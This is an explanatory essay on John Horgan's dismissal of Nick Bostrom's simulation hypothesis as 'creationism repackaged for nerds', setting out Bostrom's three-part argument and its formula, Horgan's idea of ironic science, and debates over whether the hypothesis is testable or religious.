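# John Horgan's criticism of Nick Bostrom and the simulation hypothesis

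## Bostrom's simulation argument and Horgan's idea of ironic science

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that our world is a computer simulation built and run by a far more advanced civilization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea famous with a 2003 paper. The American science journalist John Horgan dismissed the hypothesis as "creationism repackaged for nerds" in *The Rise of Neo-Geocentrism* (2023).

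Bostrom's doctoral work was on the foundations of probability and on self-locating belief, the problem of how to reason when you don't know which of several observers you are. He ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which researched humanity's long-range prospects, and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), about the dangers of advanced AI. Horgan was a staff writer at Scientific American from 1986 to 1997 and published his best-known book, *The End of Science*, in 1996. He began the column Cross-Check at the magazine in 2010. In 2023 he relaunched it on his own website, where he describes himself as especially hard on scientists who promote "flimsily supported big ideas".

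### The argument

Much confusion comes from mixing up the simulation argument and the simulation hypothesis. The hypothesis is that we live in a simulation. The argument starts from what future civilizations could do, and its conclusion is that at least one of three propositions is true. Only one of the three involves the hypothesis.

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, begins by assuming substrate-independence, the idea from the philosophy of mind that a mind does not have to run on a biological brain. On this assumption, a computer that reproduced a human brain's computations in enough detail, for example at the level of individual synapses, would produce conscious experience. Bostrom does not defend the assumption at length. He notes that it is widely accepted, though not beyond dispute, and that he needs only a modest version of it. For instance, he does not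 have to assume that every machine that behaves like a person is conscious. Someone who rejects even the modest version can reject the argument, because on that view future computers would contain only models of people.

Bostrom next estimates whether a "posthuman" civilization, one that has acquired most of the technology that physical law allows, would have enough computing power to run an ancestor simulation. This is a simulation of the civilization's own past, detailed enough for the people in it to be conscious. It would need only enough physical detail that those people noticed nothing odd. The program could leave out the interior of the Earth, keep the distant stars crude, and fill in the microscopic world whenever somebody looked through a microscope. Nearly all of the computing power would then be used to simulate brains.

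Bostrom estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. He assumes 100 billion people, 50 years of life each, 30 million seconds in a year and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain. These figures give a total about fifteen times as large, 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷, but the slip is harmless, since he says that an error of several orders of magnitude would not matter much. By one rough estimate, a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second using only design principles that engineers already understand. Even at the high end of the corrected range, one such computer could simulate the mental history of humankind tens of thousands of times every second, and a posthuman civilization might build a great many of them.

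So the possible number of simulated people is enormous. To turn this into a proportion, Bostrom uses three quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilizations that survive to become posthuman.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor simulations and have the means to do it.
- N is the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those interested civilizations runs. (The paper writes it as N with a bar and a subscript I.)

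Suppose that H people, on average, live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman. Each ancestor simulation replays that stretch of history, so it adds about H simulated people. For every H people who live outside simulations there are then f_P × f_I × N × H who live inside them. Divide the simulated people by the total, and H cancels. The fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

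**f_sim = f_P f_I N / (f_P f_I N + 1)**

This is a statement about populations. To apply it to you, Bostrom also needs what he calls the bland principle of indifference. If you know that a fraction x of all people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no information about which group you belong to, then your credence (degree of belief) that you live in one should also be x. He compares this to carrying a stretch of "junk" DNA. If 30 per cent of the population have a certain sequence, nothing about a person reveals it, and you have never been tested, you should think it 30 per cent likely that you have it. This holds even if the carriers all differ from you in other ways.

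The principle is bland because it applies only to the question of which observer you are. It doesn't justify splitting your belief evenly between any two theories you know nothing about. It also doesn't apply to anyone who has relevant information. Bostrom thinks very prominent people may have a little, because simulators might simulate only some people and might prefer famous ones. In *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he told Raskin that Donald Trump or Elon Musk would have to wonder at some point about the odds of being who they are, though he doubted that such considerations had a huge effect.

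Now look at the formula again. N is extremely large if the cost estimates are anywhere near right. The only way to keep f_sim away from 1 is for f_P or f_I to be extremely small. Hence Bostrom's conclusion, that at least one of the following is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level ever become posthuman (f_P ≈ 0).
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations (f_I ≈ 0).
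3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation (f_sim ≈ 1), in which case we almost certainly do as well.

Nobody knows the real values, but invented ones can illustrate the logic. Let f_P be 0.01, f_I be 0.01 and N be 1,000,000. Then 99 per cent of civilizations like ours never reach a posthuman stage, and 99 per cent of those that do have no interest in simulating their ancestors. But because each interested civilization runs a million simulations on average, f_P f_I N is still 100, so f_sim is 100/101, and about 99 per cent of people are simulated. By the estimates above, a single planet-sized computer could finish a million runs in about fifteen seconds.

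Now leave f_P and N alone and cut f_I to 0.00000001, so that one posthuman civilization in a hundred million runs ancestor simulations. The product drops to 0.0001, and f_sim to about 0.01 per cent. Only one person in ten thousand lives in a simulation, and you should be very confident that you are not that person. (The balance tips where f_P f_I N equals 1; there, half of all people live in simulations.)

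Bostrom's reasoning does not favour either of these worlds. The same formula applies in both, and the three-part conclusion is true in both, in the first because f_sim is close to 1 and in the second because f_I is close to 0. Whether we live in a simulation depends on the values of f_P and f_I, which the argument does not provide.

f_P could be very small if some technology nearly always destroys the civilization that develops it. In 2003, Bostrom's candidate was self-replicating nanotechnology. A civilization could also survive but stall, or collapse and never recover. A tiny f_I is stranger, because it requires almost every advanced civilization to end up not running ancestor simulations. Posthumans might all come to regard the simulations as immoral because of the suffering inside them, but they would also need a way to stop dissenters. Or they might lose interest, having little left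 to learn from their past and easier ways to enjoy themselves.

The published formula also had a mistake, which Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) reported eight years later in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*. They point out that H cancels only if civilizations that run simulations have had about as many people, before they become posthuman, as civilizations that don't. Suppose there are just two civilizations. One has a thousand billion people and dies out, while the other has one billion people, becomes posthuman and simulates its history a hundred times. The formula gives f_sim = 50/51, about 98 per cent, but only 100 billion of the 1,101 billion people are simulated, which is about 9 per cent.

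They offer two repairs, either of which is enough to save the three-part conclusion. One is the weak assumption that the populations do not differ by some astronomical factor, such as a million. If simulating civilizations typically had 100 billion people before their posthuman stage, the others would need to average more than 100 million billion to violate this assumption, and a steady world population of 20 billion would take some 100 million years to get there. The other repair is to compare only people at the same point in history, for example those born around the invention of the first fast computer chips. Lasting millions of years without running simulations does not increase the number of people a civilization had born at that point.

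### How likely Bostrom thinks it is

Since the argument leaves the question open, Bostrom's own opinion of the hypothesis is a separate matter, and he has given it several times. In the 2003 paper he thought it sensible to spread one's credence "roughly evenly" over the three propositions. Two years later, Bostrom (2005), in *Why Make a Matrix?*, wrote that the probability might well be below 50 per cent and that "something like 20%" seemed reasonable. He repeated the figure to the New York Times columnist John Tierney (2007), in *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy's Couch*, this time as a "gut feeling, and it's nothing more than that". (Tierney's own gut feeling was higher, maybe better than even.)

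Bostrom has since stopped giving a specific probability for the simulation hypothesis. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) assigns it a "substantial probability" and explains that a number could suggest more precision than he has. He adds that one can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis, and that people who find it obvious which of the argument's three propositions is true are mostly overconfident, whichever one they pick.

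The 20 per cent is a judgement about how likely civilizations are to die out or lose interest, not an output of the formula, and the person who made it says there is no strong evidence either way. A reader who thinks that advanced civilizations would almost never simulate their ancestors can put the figure close to zero without finding any fault in the 2003 paper. Similarly, Harris argues for the lack-of-interest proposition in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* and concludes that a high probability for the hypothesis is premature.

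### Ironic science

In *The End of Science*, published several years before Bostrom's paper, Horgan argued that the great era of discovery in pure science is probably over, mainly because of its success. In a 1997 summary, *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, he wrote that researchers already have a map of physical reality, from quarks to galaxies, and a history of the universe from the big bang to the present. He believed that both were essentially true and would still hold in a hundred or even a thousand years. He therefore expected most scientists to spend their careers filling in details or finding applications.

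Horgan's idea of "ironic science" draws on the literary critic Harold Bloom, who saw modern poets as latecomers struggling against predecessors they cannot surpass. Horgan thinks ambitious physicists face the same problem with Newton and Einstein, but are worse off because Newton's and Einstein's theories are true as well as beautiful. *How Harold Bloom, the Late Literary Critic, Helped Me Write The End of Science*, published when Bloom died, reprints an excerpt from Horgan's book that defines ironic science as science in a "speculative, post-empirical mode". Like literary criticism, it produces opinions that are at best interesting and provoke further comment, but "it does not converge on the truth". It never yields confirmed surprises that make scientists revise their basic picture of the world.

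Horgan's standard example from physics is superstring theory, which holds that all matter, energy, space and time arise from string-like particles in a space of ten or more dimensions. A superstring is supposedly as small next to a proton as a proton is next to the solar system. Horgan wrote in 1997 that physicists would need an accelerator 1,000 light years around to probe that scale directly, while the solar system measures about one light day.

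The label is only partly an insult. Horgan says in the book that ironic science at its best keeps us in awe of the universe, as great art or philosophy does. He was blunter in a later Scientific American column, *What Is "Ironic Science"?*, where he described his targets as claims "that are intended to be taken seriously but shouldn't be".

The category is very broad, though. It includes superstrings, which are out of reach because the machine needed would be too large, and another of Horgan's favourite questions, "Why is there something rather than nothing?", which no amount of money would bring within reach. The column also includes psychoanalysis, Marxism, evolutionary psychology and every grand unified theory of consciousness. Neither the column nor the 1997 summary lists Bostrom as an example, so calling the simulation hypothesis ironic science means applying Horgan's definition for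 him. That is a small step, since the multiverse (the idea that our universe is one of many) is among his favourite examples.

Horgan stood by his thesis in a preface to the 2015 edition and has since come to doubt part of it. In 2002 he bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for string theory or any other unified theory by 2020, and he won. But in 2020 he set out to learn quantum mechanics, including the mathematics, and it shook him. In *My Doubts about The End of Science*, Horgan (2023) writes that he once described particle physics as resting on the "firm foundation" of quantum mechanics. He now calls that a joke, because experts cannot agree on what the theory implies about matter, space, time or mind. He suggests that perhaps we should treat such theories as calculating devices that predict the results of experiments and bear only an obscure relation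 to nature, and physics looks to him "ripe for revolution".

These doubts affect Horgan's idea of ironic science as well as his forecast. He defined ironic science by contrast with real science, and in the Scientific American column he had listed quantum mechanics among science's permanent truths. If quantum mechanics may be only a useful device, the contrast has to rest on something weaker than truth, presumably on the fact that quantum mechanics makes predictions that experimenters can check and superstring theory, so far, does not. That would still be a real difference, and Horgan hasn't clearly given up the contrast based on truth. In April 2024 he published a column titled *Defending My Naïve Realism*.

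## What Horgan has written about the simulation hypothesis

Horgan's known comments on the simulation hypothesis would fit on a page or two. The main one, and the only one that names Bostrom, is a list entry in *The Rise of Neo-Geocentrism*. Horgan also spent a paragraph on the hypothesis in a 2016 talk, *My Bunk-Bashing Diatribe at a Deepak Chopra Conference*, and asked about simulated universes in at least four interviews. No title in his index of Cross-Check columns from January 2023 to March 2026 contains Bostrom's name or the word "simulation", though the columns themselves may discuss either.

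Horgan first published *The Rise of Neo-Geocentrism* in Scientific American, probably in late 2016, since he mentions a September meeting organized by the alternative-medicine entrepreneur Deepak Chopra, where he spoke that year. He put a revised version on his own site on 25 September 2023.

### Neo-geocentrism

Horgan traces geocentrism, the old belief that the sun, planets and stars circle the Earth, to the self-centredness we are born with. A small child cares only about its own experiences. As it grows up, it extends the same regard to its family, its tribe and finally its species. For most of history people assumed that the cosmos existed for our sake, until Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo began to free us from that belief. *Neo-geocentrism and mysticism*, by the blogger SocraticGadfly (2020), quotes a later passage in which Horgan ranks this shift among "humanity's greatest triumphs".

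Horgan uses the term "neo-geocentrism" for modern theories that put mind back at the centre of reality. He objects that, as far as we know, consciousness belongs only to brains, which evolved quite recently on one planet. He argues that theories that spread consciousness throughout the universe, or make it the cause of the big bang, treat a local phenomenon as a cosmic one.

The 2016 list has seven entries:

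- Information theories of consciousness. The mathematician Claude Shannon defined information by a system's capacity to surprise an observer, and Horgan takes this to presuppose a conscious observer.
- Integrated information theory, from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Horgan reads it as implying that any system of interacting parts is conscious, even a proton with its three quarks.
- Quantum theories of consciousness, such as the physicist John Wheeler's "participatory universe", whose existence somehow depends on us.
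- Orchestrated objective reduction, from the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. They hold that consciousness arises when a quantum system collapses from several possible states into one, which happens in all matter.
- The simulation hypothesis.
- The anthropic principle, that the universe must be as we observe it because otherwise we would not be here to observe it. Horgan calls this a tautology.
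- Buddhism, which in his view makes the cosmos a stage for our spiritual journey.

In 2023 Horgan dropped the anthropic principle and added QBism, an interpretation in which quantum mechanics describes our beliefs about reality rather than reality itself.

The simulation hypothesis is an odd member of this group because it doesn't imply that protons are conscious or that observers bring the world into being. Horgan does not explain why he includes it. One guess is that he means a simulated world would exist for the sake of the minds in it, or that a mind would have designed it.

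Horgan's remark about brains bears on Bostrom's argument, though Horgan doesn't use it that way. Someone who thinks that only brains can be conscious can reject substrate-independence, and therefore the argument, without bringing in religion. Horgan makes the weaker claim that brains are the only conscious things we know of.

### The passage on Bostrom

The 2016 entry is three sentences long, about sixty words. It begins with Descartes, who worried that a demon might be deceiving him about the whole world. According to Horgan, Bostrom has revived this "conceit" with the conjecture that "we are living in a computer simulation", one that "a high-tech civilization" runs. The last sentence lists the physicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the philosopher David Chalmers and the entrepreneur Elon Musk as sympathizers and delivers the verdict about creationism. He gives no argument for it. (A Big Think summary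 credits Horgan with asking who simulates the simulators, but neither version contains that objection.)

In the 2023 version, Horgan replaces the high-tech civilization with "an alien hacker. Or something." He also softens his verdict, writing that the hypothesis "strikes me as" creationism repackaged for nerds.

Both versions misdescribe Bostrom. He argued that at least one of three propositions is true, not that we live in a simulation. The words Horgan puts in quotation marks are close to the third proposition, that we are "almost certainly living in a computer simulation". Horgan leaves out the other two, although extinction or a lack of interest in such simulations would also make Bostrom's conclusion true. He also leaves out Bostrom's reasoning about computing power and numbers of people. His verdict is therefore about the hypothesis and doesn't address Bostrom's argument.

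Horgan attributes the simulation hypothesis to Bostrom, and one more clause would have corrected the attribution. His entry is sixty words, though, so it had to leave things out, and the hypothesis is what most people talk about.

Horgan had aliens in mind before he wrote the first version, so the alien hacker is not a new distortion. In the spring of 2016, in Scientific American's *Scott Aaronson Answers Every Ridiculously Big Question I Throw at Him*, he asked the computer scientist about a universe created by "superintelligent aliens". He used nearly the same phrase at Chopra's meeting in September. The "high-tech civilization" in the first version is the closest he came to Bostrom's posthuman civilization.

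Bostrom says in his FAQ that his hypothesis formally covers alien simulators, but that mentioning them is redundant because whichever civilization built the computer is by definition our "home" civilization. He concentrates on ancestor simulations because the people in them have experiences like those of the simulators' own ancestors, so he can count simulated and unsimulated people as one group and ask what fraction of it is simulated. He thinks it less clear that this reasoning works for observers who are very different from one another, and he sees no obvious way to estimate how likely the simulators are to resemble us, except by speculating about their motives. If the simulator is a lone alien hacker, there is no such group to count, and the hypothesis becomes a conjecture, as Horgan says.

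### Descartes' demon

Bostrom rejects the comparison with Descartes. Descartes needed no evidence for his demon, because his worry was only that he could not rule it out, but the simulation argument depends on evidence about what future computers could do. If we learned that no civilization could ever build a computer powerful enough to run an ancestor simulation, the demon would be as troubling as before, but Bostrom would have no reason to think that simulated people might outnumber everyone else.

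The conclusions differ as well. Bostrom's argument is supposed to show something about the world, namely that one of the three propositions is true. An argument that showed only that we can't be *certain* we are not simulated would be as uninteresting as one about rare brains in vats. If an infinite universe contains a few such brains, fed with false experiences, perhaps you should not put your chance of being one of them at exactly zero. But if they are rare enough, Bostrom says, you have no ground for seriously doubting that you have an ordinary body.

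Unlike a sceptic, who begins with doubt and demands a reason to give it up, Bostrom begins by granting that the world is roughly as we think it is. He then argues that our beliefs about technology commit us to the three-part conclusion.

This starting point seems to undermine itself. If we live in a simulation, the physics we have learned may describe only the simulation and tell us nothing about the world that contains the computer. Bostrom replies by taking the two possibilities in turn. If we are in a simulation, then the third proposition is true. If we are not, our evidence about computers is sound and the original reasoning goes through. At least one of the three is true either way. (Strictly, our being in a simulation does not show that almost everyone is, so the first half of the reply works only if the third proposition is about us and not about the whole population.)

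So the comparison with the demon misrepresents Bostrom's argument, though it is fairer to the hypothesis. A simulated person would be mistaken about what causes their experiences, like the demon's victim, and Bostrom accepts that the simulators could easily keep us from finding out. But he would consider the simulated world part of reality, along with the computer that runs it and the civilization that built the computer, rather than an illusion.

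### The moral complaint

Horgan was harsher at Chopra's meeting, where he called the idea that super-intelligent aliens are simulating our universe the "worst cosmic meme". He said it evoked *The Matrix* and the mystical doctrine that the world is an illusion. He called it bunk, and also "immoral" because it trivialized real wars, poverty, injustice and suffering. He blamed Tyson and Musk, among others, and did not mention Bostrom.

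Just before this, he had dismissed string theory and multiverses, arguing that nobody can verify or falsify them. He did not repeat that objection for the simulation hypothesis. He probably thought it applied, but that is an inference from the order of the talk.

The moral complaint doesn't work against the hypothesis in its usual form. Bostrom assumes that simulated people are conscious, so people in a simulated famine would suffer as much as people in any other. He says that if we live in a simulation, we should, to a first approximation, do the same as if we don't. He recommends brushing your teeth and being kind to other people and animals.

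The complaint is stronger against a variant Bostrom describes, which Horgan doesn't mention, in which simulators fully simulate only a few prominent people and fill in everybody else with techniques that need less computation and produce no consciousness. Much of the suffering in such a world would be only apparent, and a person who believed they lived in one might feel free to ignore it. Even against this variant, the moral complaint cannot support Horgan's claim that the idea is bunk, because a belief can make people callous and still be true.

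### What he asked scientists

Several of the people Horgan interviewed have given fuller objections to the simulation hypothesis than he has, but his column doesn't draw on them.

Aaronson's answer depended on whether we could ever find evidence of the simulating aliens. If we could, he said, they would be much like the gods of traditional religions, apart from details such as their motives, and we should doubt them for the same reason, that there is no evidence of them. If we could not, even in principle, then removing the aliens would simplify any theory that includes them, and he doesn't care about them. The first half of this answer is close to Horgan's line about creationism, which he published some months later, but there is no sign that Horgan took it from Aaronson.

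That summer, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan asked the economist Robin Hanson about "all the chatter" on the subject. Hanson, who then held a position at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, doubted that he was living in a simulation because he didn't think people in the future would be interested enough in people like us. He pointed out that we spend very little time simulating typical farmers or foragers. His argument supports the second of Bostrom's three propositions, and it engages with Bostrom's reasoning in a way that Horgan's column does not. It isn't decisive, because a few civilizations with cheap enough computers could run enough simulations to make up for the others' lack of interest.

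Horgan revealed more of his own thinking in an interview with Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica and investigates whether simple programs can describe nature. (Wolfram (2017), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, dates the exchange to 8 March.) In *Polymath Stephen Wolfram Defends His Computational Theory of Everything*, Horgan suggested to him that computation, like information, "presupposes the existence of mind". On this view, anyone who suggests that the universe is a computer is guilty of anthropomorphism, or perhaps of deism, with God as the mind that the computation is for.

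Wolfram denied both the premise and the description of his work. He said that computation is just following definite rules. An equation can describe the Earth's orbit without little machines inside the Earth solving it, and a program might likewise describe the universe without anything running it. This is a good answer for Wolfram, but believers in the simulation hypothesis can't use it. Their hypothesis says that somebody built a machine, so Horgan's suspicion of deism fits it better than Wolfram's.

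Later in the interview Horgan asked whether Wolfram had ever suspected "that God exists, or that we live in a simulation", pairing the two as he had in the column. Wolfram imagined a civilization at the Planck scale, the minute distances at which physicists expect their current theories to fail, arranging things so that our universe works as it does. But he holds that a very wide range of natural processes, including those in a civilization, are computationally equivalent, and he concluded that it makes no sense to think of our universe as a simulation. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder quoted the part about the tiny civilization with dismay on her blog Backreaction, though she added that Wolfram does not believe in the hypothesis. Wolfram's reason does not seem to address Bostrom's question of whether anyone built the computer, since two processes can be equally complex even if only one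 was designed.

The most recent of these exchanges is Horgan's November 2024 interview with the physicist Frank Tipler, *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (Horgan, 2024). Tipler believes that the universe will eventually become a gigantic computer with godlike powers. When Horgan asked whether we are living in a simulation, Tipler said "Of course", by which he meant that physical laws govern reality and that a Programmer of infinite complexity determines them. Bostrom's simulators, by contrast, would be natural beings, probably finite, and subject to the laws of their own world. Horgan did not comment on Tipler's answer.

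### His agnosticism

Horgan is less confident at the end of *The Rise of Neo-Geocentrism* than its jokes suggest. In the first version, he admits that he understands the appeal of these theories. He gave up Catholicism by his early teens, but psychedelic drugs made him suspect that the universe was designed for us. After a trip in 1981, he believed for a while that we were the work of a God with multiple-personality disorder. He later took up some of Wheeler's ideas. The "cold, hard skeptic" in him rejects neo-geocentrism as a projection of our fears and desires. Yet "militant materialism and atheism" also bother him, because they belittle our craving for meaning and overlook how improbable our existence is.

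In the 2023 version, Horgan cut the story of the 1981 trip but conceded more, writing that his experiences with psychedelics and meditation make him wonder "whether the neo-geocentrists are onto something". He ends both versions by recommending agnosticism, arguing that no theory or theology can do justice to our existence (in 2016) or to the weirdness of the world (in 2023).

Horgan has since retold the trip in terms that sound closer to a simulation. In *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?*, Horgan (2026) remembers becoming, at the end of time, an all-powerful cosmic computer that went mad because it could not work out why anything exists. He does not connect this to the simulation hypothesis.

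Horgan calls the simulation hypothesis repackaged creationism but also recommends agnosticism. His treatment of the multiverse suggests how he might reconcile the two. In *Multiverses Are Pseudoscientific Bullshit*, Horgan (2024) writes that he is no more a multiverse denier than a God denier, since science cannot settle whether either exists. He rejects the claim that multiverse theories are science. If he takes the same view of the simulation hypothesis, which he hasn't said, he is not claiming to know that it is false.

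## Whether the hypothesis is untestable or religious

Horgan's case against multiverses seems to apply to the simulation hypothesis too. In *Multiverses Are Pseudoscientific Bullshit*, Horgan argues that physicists have no evidence of other universes and no good ideas for getting any, so theories about them are pseudoscience. He takes this standard from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would prove it wrong. In *The Popper Paradox*, Horgan (2023) calls the principle "quite useful" and says that multiverse theories fail it, along with astrology and psychoanalysis. Neither column mentions simulations, so using the principle against Bostrom extends Horgan's view.

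Hibbard (2007) made the charge directly in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a letter he sent to the New York Times after Tierney's column. He wrote that nobody can test the idea and that language lets us pose questions that have no answers. He added that we may as well believe that the simulator is God and sometimes steps in to give Moses commandments.

### Could anything count against it?

Bostrom thinks the hypothesis is clearly testable. The simulators could make a window pop up in front of you, with a message saying that you live in a simulation and a link for more information. The window would confirm the hypothesis, but Popper asked for observations that could refute it, and those are much harder to think of. No such window has appeared, but a believer can always say that the simulators prefer to stay hidden.

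Bostrom's better answer is that if at least one of his three propositions is true, evidence against one makes the others more likely. If we discovered a hazard that destroys practically every civilization before it matures, extinction would become more probable and simulation less. If we came close to technological maturity without finding such a hazard, the probabilities would move the other way. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if we ever ran ancestor simulations of our own, we would have to conclude that we live in a simulation. He admits that no simple experiment is likely to settle the matter soon, but says the same is true of most theoretical science.

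So evidence can bear on the hypothesis without being able to refute it. *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, an essay on a University of Pittsburgh website, argues that falsifiability doesn't mark the boundary of science, but that an unfalsifiable claim may have a different problem, such as weak empirical support. The simulation hypothesis does have that problem. The astronomer David Kipping began a calculation by giving equal odds to a simulated and an unsimulated world. In Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?*, Bostrom called this use of the principle of indifference "rather shaky", because one could divide up the possibilities differently and get any result. He was right, but his own suggestion in 2003, to spread one's belief roughly evenly over the three propositions, is open to the same objection.

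Defenders of the multiverse have a reply to Horgan that believers in the simulation hypothesis can't use. According to Scientific American's *Are Parallel Universes Unscientific Nonsense?*, other universes are predictions of certain theories, not a theory themselves, so a critic has to show either that the theory is wrong or that it doesn't imply them. Tipler similarly argued, in an email that Horgan printed under his column, that we should accept the consequences of a well-tested theory, however crazy, until an experiment shows the theory's limits. No well-tested theory implies that we live in a simulation, and neither does Bostrom's argument, which leads only to the three-part conclusion.

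The argument is different, because anyone can dispute its premises in the ordinary way. Aaronson disputes them in *On whether we’re living in a simulation*. He argues that any computer our descendants build has to fit inside our universe, so the worlds they simulate will presumably be smaller than ours. By the same reasoning, whoever simulates us lives in a universe bigger than ours and would not be our descendants. Aaronson acknowledges that this conclusion can be avoided if the simulation is only a rough approximation, with faraway galaxies left vague, but he finds such escapes "metaphysically confusing". Bostrom assumed that kind of approximation from the start, so the objection doesn't refute him, but it shows how much his argument depends on the assumption.

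Aaronson wrote this up after a panel in early 2024 with Chalmers, who quipped that a lack of empirical consequences makes something a bad scientific question but a good philosophical one. Chalmers also argued that the question must at least be meaningful. If we ran a simulation, it would be true that its inhabitants were simulated, even if they could never find out, so the same claim about us is either true or false. Aaronson would only call such a question "pre-meaningful", meaning that he would listen to an argument that it has a meaning.

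Popper once gave Horgan a defence similar to Chalmers's. In a 1992 interview, Horgan asked him whether the falsification principle was itself falsifiable. Popper gently told him that the question was silly, because the principle belongs to philosophy, not empirical science. Bostrom can say the same of his argument, which he published in a philosophy journal. This defence is less useful to people who present the simulation hypothesis as a discovery about physics.

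### Looking for the grid

Physicists have proposed one serious test, in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012). The paper starts from a method physicists already use to simulate the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. The method replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points, or lattice, and calculates only at those points. The simulated "universes" are a few femtometres across, a little wider than a proton. Beane and colleagues suppose that our universe also runs on a cubic lattice, programmed in the way that takes the least computation, and ask what signs of the lattice we would notice.

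On a cubic grid, a particle moving along the edges of the cubes behaves slightly differently from one moving diagonally across them. For ordinary particles the difference is far too small to detect, but it grows with energy, because energetic particles have shorter wavelengths and are more affected by the gaps between grid points. The best place to look for it is therefore in cosmic rays, the most energetic particles known.

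Cosmic rays already have an energy limit, because protons above about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts collide with the faint microwave radiation left over from the big bang and lose energy. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of advanced technology that still lists the lattice test, gives this figure. Beane and colleagues use one about twelve times higher. A lattice would impose a second limit, and wider spacing would make that limit lower. Cosmic rays reach around 10²⁰ electronvolts, so the lattice points can be no more than about 10⁻²⁷ metres apart, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton.

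If the spacing is close to that maximum, the directions of the most energetic rays should show the symmetry of a cube. The University of Washington's announcement of the work said that those rays would not travel along the edges of the lattice. If the spacing is much smaller, collisions with the microwave radiation stop the rays before they can reveal the lattice.

A cubic pattern would be a major discovery, but it would not show that anybody had built the grid, because space might be made that way. Failing to find one would prove even less. Reasons to Believe, a Christian organisation, has reported that the data so far give no indication of a simulation, but a finer grid or better programming could have hidden the pattern. Beane and colleagues note that human physicists already use improved methods that mask much of the effect, and they think only the earliest universe simulations would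 lack them. They still hold that simulators with finite resources would need some spacing between the points, and that discovery therefore remains possible in principle.

Bostrom objects that a uniform grid covering the whole observable universe would be "wildly computationally profligate". His simulators would give people plausible experiences and fill in the physics only where somebody looked. So the lattice test applies to simulations that compute everything from the particles up, which is not the kind his argument describes. Bostrom adds that simulators could falsify our instrument readings. He also doubts that we should run a decisive test if we found one, because simulators who wanted an undisturbed history might shut ours down once we knew we were simulated.

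The same flexibility protects the hypothesis from apparent refutations. In 2017 the physicists Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin argued that classical computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum systems, and some media outlets reported that scientists had proved we do not live in a simulation. Bostrom answered that the simulators could use quantum computers or cheat.

Hossenfelder thinks this kind of answer is much too easy. On Backreaction, she argues that anyone proposing another explanation of our observations must first reproduce what general relativity and the standard model of particle physics already explain. Nobody has derived both from a universe made of bits, or even quantum bits. A grid also conflicts with special relativity, and physicists have looked for the violations it should cause and found none. She calls the simulation hypothesis unscientific because it adds an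 intelligent being who wrote the code, but she has no objection to the bare idea that the universe computes (Hossenfelder 2021).

She also answers the suggestion that simulators could skip most of the physics. For the hypothesis to be likely, she argues, there must be a great many simulated people, and the efficient way to make their world convincing is to put them in it together. They then form societies and do science, so the programmer has to work out what each of them is about to check and supply data that agree with all earlier measurements. If the programmer could predict all this, she says, there would be no point in running the simulation.

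The last step is weak because a computer running your brain can register that you are reaching for a microscope without having predicted the next century. Bostrom's simulators can also rewind to a saved point or edit the memory of anyone who notices a mistake. Her question about where the consistent data would come from is harder to answer. In a comment on Aaronson's post, she said that anyone who knew how to get the right answers without simulating the whole system should tell climate scientists. Bostrom relies here on what a superintelligence with aeons of practice could do, which nobody can check. It may be true, but the more he relies on it, the less any result in physics can count against his argument.

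### Whether it is creationism

Bostrom compared simulators to gods before Horgan did, in the original paper. The simulators made the world we see. They are "omnipotent" in that they can break its physical laws and "omniscient" in that they can monitor everything in it. They could reward or punish us, and they could give us an afterlife by running us again somewhere else. Because they might be simulated too, they would have reason to fear the judgement of more powerful gods at the levels below them. Even the people at the bottom level, who are not simulated, could not be sure of it and might behave well just in case. Bostrom called the possible study of this hierarchy a "naturalistic theogony" (a theogony is an account of the origin of the gods).

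Bostrom seems to enjoy the comparison to religion. He tells of a lifelong atheist who became an agnostic immediately after hearing the argument. On his website, *The Simulation Argument*, he quotes the philosopher David Pearce calling the argument perhaps "the first interesting argument for the existence of a Creator in 2000 years", and labels this an "exaggerated compliment".

But Bostrom's gods are natural beings, and they have revealed nothing to us. He says the best way to learn how they set up our world is to study it scientifically, which is close to the opposite of what a creationist would say. His reasoning also differs from the traditional design argument, which starts from some feature of the world, such as the eye, and infers that someone must have made it. Bostrom's reasoning depends on how many simulated people there are, so it would work just as well in an ugly, badly organized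 world.

Biblical creationism also makes claims that evidence has refuted. Why Evolution Is True's *Can scientific theories be falsified?* (2020) cites Darwin's example that oceanic islands lack native mammals, freshwater fish and amphibians. A creator had no obvious reason to leave them out, but evolution and the limits on how animals spread explain their absence. An ancestor simulation doesn't conflict with Darwin, since it replays a history in which the simulators' own ancestors evolved. Horgan's comparison is therefore hard to reconcile with the charge that the simulation hypothesis is untestable, because the creationism that biologists refuted was testable. The hypothesis seems closer to the untestable version of creationism in which God made the rocks look old.

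A better match comes from philosophy. In *An Argument for Humean Creationism*, Everett (2010) argues that a non-Biblical form of creationism is probably true. He takes it from David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, which considers the possibility that intelligent but imperfect beings, much like ourselves, made the world. If Horgan had meant this kind of creationism, his description would be fair, but much weaker as a criticism.

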